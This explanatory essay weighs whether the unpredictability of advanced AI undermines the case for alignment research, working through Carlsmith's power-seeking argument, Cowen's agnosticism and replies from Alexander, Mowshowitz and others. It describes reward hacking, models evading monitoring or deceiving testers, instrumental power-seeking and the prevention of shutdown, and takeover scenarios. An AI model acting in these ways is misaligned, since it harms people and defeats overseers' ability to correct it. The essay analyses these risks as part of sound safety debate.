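# Does the unpredictability of advanced AI weaken the case for alignment work?

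## What is unpredictable about advanced AI, and what alignment work is meant to do

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. Some of it deals with chatbots and coding tools already in use, but much of its urgency comes from systems that nobody has built yet. These include *superintelligence*, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and, more broadly, *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can say in detail what such systems would do, and people who accept this still disagree about whether it weakens the case for alignment work.

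Some conclude from this unpredictability that fears of catastrophe are unfounded. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, treats AI catastrophe as one distant possibility among many. Others want to start steering AI now because they cannot count on seeing trouble before it arrives. Still others would slow the technology down until someone understands it better. A few writers doubt that anyone can tell whether alignment work does good or harm overall. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) bases this doubt on the many relevant futures that people cannot conceive of.

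The dispute is pressing because AI systems are improving fast. One measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. As of February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

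### What counts as aligned

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes alignment from competence. An AI system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a share price. The designer did not intend the loss, but Carlsmith does not count this behaviour as misaligned, because the system was still pursuing the objective the designer intended. He calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this distinction in every case. Alignment in this sense is only part of making AI turn out well, because designers can have bad intentions.

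A system can end up with the wrong objective even when its designers are careful. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, the designer rewards results without specifying how to achieve them, and training adjusts the system until it earns more reward. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game with in-game points as its reward. Points seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but the system learned to steer in circles and keep collecting points instead of racing.

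Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards of success. A *practically aligned* system does not misbehave, in his sense, on any input it will in fact receive, while a *fully aligned* system would not misbehave on any input that the physical conditions of our universe allow. He ultimately cares about practical alignment, but engineers who aim only at that must predict or control the inputs the system will receive, which they would not need to do for a fully aligned system. Some alignment work is therefore meant to reduce how much engineers must foresee, much as a bridge is built with a safety margin because nobody can list every load it will carry.

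### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

"Unpredictable" can mean several things. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for cases with measurable odds, such as the throw of a die, and *uncertainty* for cases where nobody can measure the odds, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Economists now often call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He can't work out the odds of success from past cases because too few similar firms have made similar decisions in similar positions.

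When the odds are known, a person can calculate an *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £50 has an expected value of 50 pence. John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, thought that for some matters, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, there was no scientific basis for calculating one. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but he added that the need to act compels people to behave as though they had done the calculation.

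Knight was less troubled by unmeasurable odds. He argued that in a single case taken by itself, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to conduct, because a person forms an estimate either way. He could imagine an intelligent person treating a decision as wholly isolated only if the person's entire fortune or life were at stake. So neither economist took unmeasurable odds as a reason to do nothing, though neither gives much reason to trust the estimates people then make.

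*Deep uncertainty* is worse. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A school-leaver choosing a profession is in a similar position. She does not know what will change the profession over forty years, cannot put odds on the possibilities, and can hardly be sure what she will want from work at fifty.

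Then there is *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes at all, or only in very coarse terms. The buyer of an old house may worry about damp and the roof but never consider that a neighbour might have a legal right to drive across the garden. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point to a puzzle. Any growth in awareness takes a person by surprise, yet people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. The buyer cannot list problems he has not thought of, but he can keep some money back for them because the house is old.

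Risk in Knight's sense does not apply to superintelligence, because there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate how often catastrophe occurs. Which of the other three conditions applies depends on what one is trying to predict.

### Five things that may be hard to predict

One unpredictable aspect of advanced AI is when a given capability will arrive. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Time horizons have been doubling since 2019, but shortages of data or energy could break that trend, and so could AI systems that begin to speed up AI research. A forecast that extends the trend may therefore be badly wrong about when a capability will arrive, even if it is right that capabilities will keep improving.

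How a system will behave is a separate matter. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did not foresee every move it made, but they did want it to play well. Carlsmith uses the case to show that unforeseen behaviour can still be intended. The boat in the racing game also behaved in a way its designers had not foreseen, but that behaviour was a failure. Designers therefore cannot tell whether a system is aligned just from being surprised by it.

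The final outcome is a separate thing to predict. Someone could correctly predict whether people will still control their own future a century from now, yet be wrong about every step along the way. An engineer might also predict quite well what one system will do next week but have no idea how a world with millions of such systems would end up.

Society's response is also hard to predict. Carlsmith expects that weaker systems may well misbehave in visible ways first, and he calls such incidents "warning shots". They might lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. They might also lead to very little. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change remains unsolved. More hopefully, he says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have.

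Finally, the effects of our own interventions are hard to predict. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect. This concern is no longer only hypothetical, since Bengio and colleagues report that penalties for evading oversight can lead models to produce outputs that get past monitoring without meeting the intended goal.

### Carlsmith's argument, step by step

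Of the many arguments for worrying about misaligned AI, Carlsmith's is convenient because he wrote it out as six premises and assigned a probability to each. It concerns existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

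Each percentage in the table is the probability Carlsmith assigns to a premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The running product is the probability that every premise so far is true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Forecast of timing |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Conditional; partly engineering, partly economics |
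| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% | Conditional claim about engineering |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Conditional forecast of behaviour and deployment |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% | Conditional forecast of society's response and the outcome |
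| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Mostly a judgement of value |

The result, about 5%, dates from April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. Both figures predate the release of ChatGPT and are best treated as historical estimates.

Alignment researchers work most directly on premise 3. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, especially when developers select systems for performance without directly understanding or controlling their objectives. He was much less sure that practical alignment would be so hard, which is why he gave the premise a probability of only 40%. He thought that training hard against observable power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing should expose many faults before deployment unless the system is actively deceiving its testers.

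Premise 4 rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Premise 5 gets a fairly low probability because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina, still falls far short of ending human control.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate, a product of six guesses, is not very reliable. When he put low and high values into the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He worried that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", of a type that usually turns out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern about AI. The estimate might also be too low, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises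 were false. Bales and colleagues found little consensus on the likelihood of catastrophe among people who study the question, some of whom expect extinction by default while others doubt that the danger is significant at all. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that the risk is plausible, not to prove it.

Carlsmith nonetheless rejects what he calls "brute agnosticism". He argues that people who care about the future and can influence it will bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that ignores AI risk, for example, is also making a bet. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a bet is unavoidable, not which one to make.

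### What the case for alignment work relies on

The argument depends little on precise timing. Carlsmith uses 2070 as a deadline but says the main reasoning does not depend on any particular period, and a later date would raise his total. Halving the probability of the first premise would halve the total to about 2.6%, which many people would still find alarming. No one has to predict particular actions either, because the argument requires only a general tendency to seek power, a rough idea of the outcome (people lose control and do not get it back), and some doubt that society would correct the problem in time.

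If nobody can know what an advanced AI system will do, that supports part of the case for alignment work. Bales and colleagues argue that if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee before deployment, well-meaning developers and regulators may be unable to prevent it. They are answering the objection that humans design these systems and that firms have strong commercial reasons to avoid a disaster.

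Carlsmith expressly leaves aside which interventions could lower the risk. So even if all six of his premises are true, they support worry, but the case for alignment work needs the further premise that the work makes catastrophe less likely on balance.

Suppose, for illustration, that research cut the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 20% and changed nothing else. The overall probability would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. If the research instead only made bad systems look safe, so that more firms deployed them and premise 4 rose from 65% to 90%, the overall probability would rise to about 7%.

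## Does not knowing the outcome make catastrophe unlikely?

Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe one premise at a time. Tyler Cowen thinks arguments of this kind mislead the people who make them. In a March 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argues that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do beyond the short term, and that people who keep arguing about AI catastrophe talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability".

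### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen's main example is the printing press. It helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea that it would have these effects. Cowen says much the same of fire and fossil fuels, and he thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including catastrophe.

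Cowen also explains why thoughtful people get more pessimistic the longer they reason about an unknown future. Destruction is easier than creation, and much easier to describe. Anyone can say in a sentence how the world might end, but nobody can explain how a whole society with advanced AI would work. At some point, Cowen says, your "inner Hayekian" has to take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that markets and customs produce an order that nobody designed. In 1800 no one could have explained how a city of ten million people would get its food every morning, but that was no evidence that such a city would starve. This is a good reason to discount the feeling that a society with advanced AI couldn't work, though it doesn't show that it will.

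Cowen then imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. People will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, he argues, so they may as well gain something from it. That is an argument about what to do, and it could be right even if catastrophe were quite likely.

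He says in the same essay that he favours "constructive work on the problem of alignment", as with any other technology, and that he has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He aims his agnosticism at the fear of catastrophe and at calls to halt AI. But if catastrophe were too remote to worry about, alignment work would be much less urgent, so his reasoning matters here even though he does not take it that far.

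### What Cowen has said since

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (May 2023), Cowen placed the burden of proof on people worried about AI risk. He thought they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power because of an uncertain danger. He still held that AI would go ahead regardless in the summer of 2026, when he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop it or slow it significantly.

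Yet Cowen makes forecasts too. At a conference in 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would change most jobs but would not cause mass unemployment. These forecasts may well be right, and they show that his agnosticism allows predictions about broad tendencies over several decades. Many people who fear catastrophe would say they are making the same kind of prediction.

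In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that people worried about an AI catastrophe spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. Few of them do, and he suspects that deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all". He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone, which would make a payout useless. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios would include a period of visible crisis in which investors could cash in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that the investment advice he has had from safety advocates was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia".

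The challenge tests the worriers' sincerity more than whether they are right. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, and thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, sees a 5% chance of such a payout and would have little time to spend it. Cowen's reply to Chivers also relies on a forecast of how a catastrophe would unfold, which is odd for a radical agnostic.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

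In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which moves from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". Alexander says he would normally try to answer the strongest version of an opponent's argument, but he had trouble working out what that was, so he offers three guesses.

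Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should keep our estimate of the risk very low unless we have strong evidence. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was going to happen. We have no record of earlier starships from which to calculate the risk, just as we have none of earlier superintelligences.

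Someone could estimate the risk from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Alexander imagines one person pointing to a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and getting a risk of about 0%. Another points to about a dozen times when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then replaced it, and gets about 100%. Alexander argues that choosing between the two classes takes as much debate as the original question.

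Both classes are poor comparisons for advanced AI. Most inventions cannot make plans, and people would not be around to count an invention that had killed everyone. The ancestors of modern humans did not design their successors, and some may have evolved into the new species rather than being wiped out. Even if inventions were a fair comparison, their record would not justify a probability of zero. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the rate. For no disasters in a hundred cases, it gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. For twelve disasters in twelve cases, it gives 13 in 14, or about 93%. These estimates are less extreme than the raw rates of 0% and 100%, but they are still almost as far apart.

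Alexander next guesses that Cowen is counting possibilities. On that reasoning, if dying is one of a hundred possible outcomes, the risk is 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago and left an empty ship. A clever person could keep adding harmless scenarios until the risk fell below half a percent, without learning anything about the aliens.

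Or perhaps Cowen thinks that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence against it either. Alexander says people have to make a best guess when proof is missing.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a deliberately minimal case for concern. It argues that reasonable uncertainty must allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Dismissing the danger therefore requires claiming to know a lot. A critic replied in the comments that the burden of proof lies with those who are worried, because a decade picked from all possible decades has far less than a 1% chance of producing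 superintelligence. The author answered that we should compare the present only with decades that follow surprising progress in AI. This dispute also depends on the choice of reference class, but here the case for the narrower class is fairly strong, because recent progress is relevant evidence, just as chest pains that began yesterday are relevant to a patient's risk of a heart attack this week.

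Cowen might object that none of the three guesses is quite what he meant. He never says that things will definitely be fine, and his remarks about blank futures are more about bad reasoning than probability. But he does say that catastrophe is a distant possibility and should not impress us much, and the essay's only support for this is the claim that every possibility is distant.

### Counting scenarios

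Suppose three people each list the ways the arrival of superintelligence might turn out, and treat every outcome on their own list as equally likely. The first lists a hundred outcomes, one of which is human extinction, and gets a 1% chance of extinction. The second lists only extinction and survival, and gets 50%. The third lists extinction, survival without control over the future, and survival with control over it, and gets 33%. All three know the same things about AI, and their answers differ only because they divided up the possibilities differently. Philosophers call this the partition problem.

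All three are using the *principle of indifference*, the rule that a person with no reason to favour any possibility should give each the same probability. It works well for dice because a die's symmetry is evidence that the faces are equally likely, but nobody has that kind of evidence about a list of futures.

Listing the possibilities more carefully does not solve the problem. Suppose people know only that society will have between one and ten years to adjust to superintelligence. If every length of time is equally likely, the chance of having less than two years is 11%. But they could just as well consider the share of the adjustment that has to happen each year, which lies between a tenth and the whole. If every share is equally likely, the chance of having less than two years is 56%.

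Alexander has the same problem near the end of his post, where he says that if someone is totally uncertain about a statement, they should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. By this rule, a person with no information about AI's outcome would have to give 50% each to the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will leave people alive but powerless, and that people will stay in control. Those probabilities add up to 150%, even though no two of the statements can be true together.

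Alexander does not base his own estimate on this rule. He put the chance of extinction at 33% after a good deal of thought, and Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has given figures from one in five to one in three. The remark about bloxors works better as a challenge to people who give a figure well below 50%, since they are no longer relying on pure ignorance and should give an argument. That is a fair challenge, but it also applies to people who say 50% or 90%.

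Ignorance alone supports neither alarm nor calm. The economist Noah Smith pointed out on his blog, Noahpinion, that people can make arguments about unforeseen catastrophe for many technologies. Video games might absorb us until we stop having children, and even universal literacy might have caused humanity to die out slowly. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to justify alarm, nobody could invent anything. This point still stands, although Smith has since become "a lot more worried" about AI killing people, as he writes in a later post, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*.

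Another gap in Cowen's reasoning is that catastrophe might not be unlikely even if every specific scenario is. Any particular five-card poker hand has less than one chance in two million, yet about two hands in three contain no ace. Suppose that all hundred scenarios on the list are equally likely and that people permanently lose control in thirty of them. Each scenario then has at most a 1% chance, but the chance of losing control is 30%.

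The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pressed this objection in a reply to Cowen. He fears advanced AI because he expects that if people build something much more intelligent than themselves, which is also faster and can copy itself, it will end up in charge of the future whatever the details. He compares this to predicting, when humans first mastered fire, that they would dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals. That prediction would have been correct, and nobody would have needed to foresee the steam engine to make it.

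Mowshowitz adds that a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and notice that most contain nothing people value. But this is the counting argument again, with the opposite result. Developers train systems on human writing and reject the ones that behave badly in tests, so they are not picking at random from all possible minds. Whether that is enough to avoid catastrophe is an open question, and we can't settle it by counting possible minds.

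He is more convincing about Cowen's plane analogy. He says he would refuse to board a plane with a 90% chance of landing safely, and if someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would start working on aircraft safety. He and Cowen hardly disagree on that last point, since Cowen funds work on AI safety.

### What wider uncertainty does to a risk

Even if ignorance alone does not produce a probability, it can change an existing one. Suppose forecasters expect a river to peak two metres below the top of a flood wall. Their forecast errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of one metre, so the river peaks within a metre of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The water will come over the wall only if the forecast is at least two standard deviations too low, which has a 2.3% chance of happening.

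Then the forecasters discover that their instruments are worse than they thought, and they double the standard deviation to two metres. Their best guess stays the same, but the top of the wall is now only one standard deviation above it, and the chance of a flood rises to 15.9%.

If their best guess had been two metres above the wall, the same discovery would have reduced the chance of a flood from 97.7% to 84.1%. Doubling the standard deviation again would reduce it further.

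| Standard deviation | Chance of a flood, best guess 2 m below the top | Chance of a flood, best guess 2 m above the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 metres | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 4 metres | 30.9% | 69.1% |

For AI, the height of the river might stand for how hard it is to align a superintelligence, and the wall for what developers will be able to manage. Learning how unreliable such forecasts are should make people who are confident that developers will cope more worried, and people who are nearly certain of doom less certain. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore a reasonable answer to someone like the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he counts among the "extreme pessimists", but a poor answer to Carlsmith, whose initial estimate of the risk was 5%. It counts most strongly against the belief that the risk is close to zero.

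The example assumes that all the danger lies on one side of a single line. Suppose instead that a canal floods if the water rises more than two metres above the expected level and strands its boats if the water falls more than two metres below it. With a standard deviation of one metre, the chance of flooding or stranding is 4.6%. It rises to 31.7% when the standard deviation doubles and to 61.7% when it doubles again, and it approaches 100% as the uncertainty keeps growing.

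Now suppose that only a narrow range of outcomes is bad. Boats hit a submerged ledge only if the water is within half a metre of the expected level, because at higher levels they float over it and at lower levels the crew can see it. In this case, more uncertainty makes an accident less likely. The chance falls from 38% to 20% when the standard deviation doubles, and to 10% when it doubles again.

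Much of the disagreement between Cowen and Mowshowitz is about what share of possible futures are catastrophic. Cowen writes as though the share were small, and Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own scenario. Mowshowitz thinks that good futures are the small share. Whether uncertainty makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on who is right, so appealing to uncertainty can't settle the disagreement.

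### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Cowen mentions the philosopher Karl Popper alongside Hayek, and Popper makes a stronger argument for agnosticism in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argues that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover later, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history either, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg have used this argument against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in our decisions now. They object in particular to treating invented probabilities about the distant future as if they were as reliable as measured ones.

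The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her saying that nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build another machine smarter than us, since anyone who knew would have done it already. She infers that there is "no rational basis for concern". Häggström replies that her argument uses no fact about AI except that the technology does not exist yet, so it would equally rule out concern about anything else not yet invented. By the same reasoning, President Roosevelt should have ignored the August 1939 letter that warned him about nuclear weapons. The argument would also rule out ordinary forecasts of economic growth, which depend mainly on technology that does not exist yet.

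Häggström is right about this, but he shows only that people can sensibly worry about a machine they don't know how to build. He does not show that such a machine is likely to arrive by 2030, and Hattiangadi could still make the weaker claim that confident predictions of that date lack good support.

Popper still allowed predictions of the form "if this happens, then that will follow", and he thought the social sciences should make and test them. Most of Carlsmith's premises have that form. Popper's argument counts against anyone who claims to know when researchers will make the next breakthrough, or which invention a hostile AI would use. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker opens his essay with this passage in evident disbelief, and some disbelief is reasonable if the passage is read as a literal forecast. But Popper's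 argument does not rule out the claim that a system with ambitious goals would have a use for money and computers, because that claim does not depend on future discoveries.

Hayek similarly thought that in complicated systems such as economies, people can often predict a general pattern but not the particular events that make it up. An economist can say that a cap on rents will probably lead to a shortage of flats without knowing who will fail to find one. Hayek's view also allows for the prediction that people will probably lose control of AI, since that is a general pattern, but anyone who makes this prediction still has to give reasons.

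Popper's argument also applies to the optimistic prediction that researchers will learn to align a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Whether they will depends on future discoveries, so nobody can be sure of it.

The worriers have more difficulty with Popper's demand for predictions people could test, because nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. Researchers can test similar claims only on weaker systems, and then argue about how far the results carry over. Popper also preferred to reform society by small steps, so that people could find their mistakes and correct them. Häggström accepts that trial and error has served humanity well, because when one inventor dies in a crash, others can improve the design. He doubts that it would work with a misaligned superintelligence, since there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

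### Long chains of argument

Other sceptics distrust long arguments that nobody has checked against experience, without holding a general theory about knowledge. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complains that people who fear AI "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning" and add one dubious assumption after another. Cowen called his own view "not far from" Pinker's. In his March 2023 essay he had mocked "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

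The argument that catastrophe is unlikely because it requires many steps has some mathematical support. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all nine are true is 39%. At 80% a step it is 13%, and at 70% it is 4%. People who find each step plausible can easily forget how quickly the combined probability falls.

But multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of only one route to disaster, and there may be others. Five independent routes with a 4% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Reassuring arguments also depend on several steps. For example, developers might notice a dangerous fault in time, understand it, find a repair that works and persuade every competitor to adopt it. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 66%. Sceptics can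 reasonably give less credence to a long argument for catastrophe, but they have to do the same for their own reassuring arguments.

David Hume similarly advised in "Of Commerce" that a man planning a particular piece of business should not connect too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets his reasoning. But he thought that sound general principles hold in the general course of things, even when they fail in particular cases. On Hume's advice, a month-by-month story about how AI takes over deserves much less trust than a general claim about what happens when people build something more capable than themselves, provided that the general claim is sound.

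In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes and tries to answer another of Pinker's empiricist objections, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs to assume only that each generation of AI will be more intelligent than the last and that AI will eventually overtake people. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as miscounting trophies on a table. GPT-4 could do such sums, and OpenAI has since used a later model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

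This is a good answer to doubts about whether AI will keep improving, but a weaker answer to the point about experiments. A machine that reasons far better than any chemist may still have to wait for a reaction to finish, and it can't run a factory that nobody has built. If Pinker is right, an AI system would probably take longer to gain power, and people would have a better chance of noticing. That would be a reason to assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the damage grows until people are permanently powerless, but it would not make the system any better aligned.

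Empiricists also have to follow the evidence when it changes. In an interview before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said of AI destroying the world, "I just don't see the evidence." He explained that the AI of the time was only "a predictive language model" and did not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do so. This was a better argument than radical agnosticism because it relied on facts about AI that other people could check. It also went out of date sooner, because companies now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In 2024 Cowen told Patel that AI had progressed faster than he had expected.

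## Predicting where a superintelligence ends up without predicting its moves

Mowshowitz expects anything much more intelligent than people to end up in charge, whatever the details. His argument combines two older ideas: that nobody can foresee what a smarter agent will do, and that people can often foresee that it will succeed.

The first idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, opens with a passage in which Vinge recalls trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the difficulty to history as a whole. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he thought science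 fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" where they could no longer extrapolate.

Even so, Vinge thought human extinction was possible. He also thought people could still affect the outcome by choosing the initial conditions, since small changes could have large effects, but he admitted that it might not be clear which changes to make.

Chess shows why a superintelligence's moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making the same moves. Arbital calls this Vinge's Principle and adds that it may fail in very simple domains. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already knows the best moves, so a superintelligence could not surprise her with better ones.

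### Stockfish and the drive to the airport

The second idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines riding to the airport through a city he doesn't know, with a friend driving. At each junction he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to make the same point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In response to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they say it depends on what one is trying to predict. If they played a match against Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than they are, they could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win. They likewise expect that as an AI system acting in the real world gets smarter,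 its exact actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that the system will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

A person can be surer of the result than of the moves that produce it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human player assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The player's forecasts for the two programs are identical move by move, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue worries him because the program has probably found something he missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

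To make this kind of prediction, though, Yudkowsky says he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. The thing being predicted need not be highly intelligent. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* commented that nobody can say when a thermostat will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can say what temperature the room will be. The reader also noted that people trust Kasparov to win because he has a record of beating ordinary masters. A superintelligence would have no such record when it first mattered, so confidence in its success has to come from argument and from the behaviour of weaker systems.

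### Forecasting without a known goal

Nobody knows what goals a future superintelligence would have, but philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes three ways to make predictions about it. If its designers manage to give it a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If people know almost nothing about its goals, they can still ask what would help it achieve nearly any goal.

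Instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's fourth premise rests, is a prediction of this last kind. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to driving. Motorists have many destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever an agent is trying to bring about, it will usually have a better chance if it survives, keeps its goal, and gains knowledge, technology and resources.
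2. The more intelligent the agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
3. Agents tend to do what they recognise as helping them reach their goals.
4. So highly intelligent agents with very different goals will probably seek the same means.

Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines a system built to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra computers to keep checking that there are 32, as long as checking doesn't set back any of its goals.

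Bostrom does not think this makes a superintelligence easy to predict, since it might pursue resources in ways nobody has thought of. But some choices are simple enough to guess. An article also titled *Instrumental convergence* describes a very capable player who must decide at the start of a game whether to gather more resources later or never gather any. A much weaker player can still be fairly sure that the stronger one will prefer to gather them.

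People also look for money and try to stay alive, and most of them harm nobody in the process. To get from convergence to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument, that most goals a trained system might have leave no room for human interests:

1. Developers using current methods cannot reliably choose or predict a system's final goals, so a superintelligence could end up with any of an enormous variety of them.
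2. It would probably have many strange goals at once, and at least some of these would always benefit from more resources.
3. Hardly any of them would be best served by keeping people alive, happy and free, especially as free people could switch the system off or build a rival.
4. A superintelligence would be capable enough to get its way.
5. So people would probably lose everything, even though the system bore them no ill will.

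The chess example supports only the fourth premise. The book's conclusion also applies only to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people.

### How far the chess comparison holds

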